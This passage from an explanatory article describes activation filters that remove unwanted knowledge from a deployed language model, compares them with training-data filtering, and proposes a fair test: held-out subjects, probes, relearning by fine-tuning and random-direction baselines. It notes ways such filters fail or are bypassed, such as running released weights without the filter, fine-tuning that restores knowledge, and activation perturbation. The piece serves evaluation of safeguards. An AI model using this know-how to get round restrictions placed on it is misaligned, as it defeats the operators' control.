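Data filtering requires a new training run, which few companies could pay for just to deploy a support assistant, and everyone who uses the resulting model gets the same restrictions. An activation filter works on a finished model and can differ between customers. The company could allow medical questions from hospitals and block them for everyone else. If the filter turned out to remove knowledge of rare error codes, the company could switch it off the same day.

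PCA and contrast filters need no training, while an SAE filter needs a trained SAE. Rauba and colleagues say their method controls the model without updating its base weights, but it depends on their earlier fine-tuning at many ranks. They also warn that per-user restrictions could enable opaque censorship or discriminatory access, and recommend transparency, monitoring and checks on how the restrictions affect different groups.

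An activation filter is easy to switch off, so it suits a model that a company runs on its own servers, where customers can't reach the software. If the company released the weights, users could run the model without the filter, whereas a model trained without the relevant data would still lack the knowledge.

There is little evidence about activation filters in real products, and it is unclear whether any developer uses one of the kind described here. Rauba and colleagues write that deployed language models "almost never" follow the principle of least privilege, and they present their method as groundwork for research. Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers filter their training data to some extent, and that developers who keep their weights private can also block requests with classifiers, including ones that read the model's activations. Those classifiers detect requests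 but do not remove anything from the activations.

### A fair test

To test a filter fairly, the software company should choose the test subjects before building it. Medicine and law might help it choose the directions and settings, for example, while chemistry and history play no part until the end. The unseen subjects are the important ones for a retaining filter, since its main promise is to remove abilities that nobody listed. The company can then proceed as follows:

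1. Measure in-scope accuracy on real customer questions that played no part in building the filter, including questions about rare features and error codes.
2. Measure how much of the model's advantage over guessing survives on the unseen subjects. If its accuracy on four-option questions falls from 60% to 40%, it keeps $(40 - 25)/(60 - 25)$, or 43%, of that advantage. A score well below 25% suggests refusals or reversed answers rather than lost knowledge.
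3. Ask the model to write full answers as well as choose among options. When EleutherAI perturbed its filtered models' activations to bring out correct answers, multiple-choice scores rose but fill-in-the-blank scores didn't. It suspects that the models had picked up general tricks for multiple-choice tests.
4. Train new probes, both linear and non-linear, at the filtered layer and every later one, as Rauba and colleagues did with linear probes at the final layer.
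5. Fine-tune the model with the filter on, once with in-scope text and once with increasing amounts of out-of-scope text, and record how many tokens restore the original accuracy.
6. Repeat the tests with a filter that deletes the same number of random directions, chosen so that activations vary about as much along them as along the real ones.

The probes in step 4 should predict the correct answer to a question, because a probe that identifies only the question's topic reveals little about the model's ability to answer it. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models had almost no medical knowledge, but a linear probe could identify medical words in them almost as accurately as in the unfiltered model. Even if every probe fails, the knowledge may survive in a form that those probes can't detect.

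In step 5, the out-of-scope text should leave out the facts the test covers, as Sondej and Yang's did. Otherwise the model may be learning those facts for the first time. The best comparison would be a model that never learned the subject, though few companies could train one. If the filtered model relearned the subject as slowly as that model learned it, that would be strong evidence that the filter had made the old knowledge unusable.

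For a comparison like the one in step 6, Jiang used random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. In one of Jiang's models, the probe's direction had no more variance than a random direction, so the tiny effect of deleting it did not show whether the model used the information.

The number of questions also matters, because a model that guesses on 1,000 four-option questions will usually score between 22% and 28%, but on 20 questions it could easily score 10% or 40%. Fine-tuning can create new ways around a filter, so the company should repeat the tests after every update to the model.
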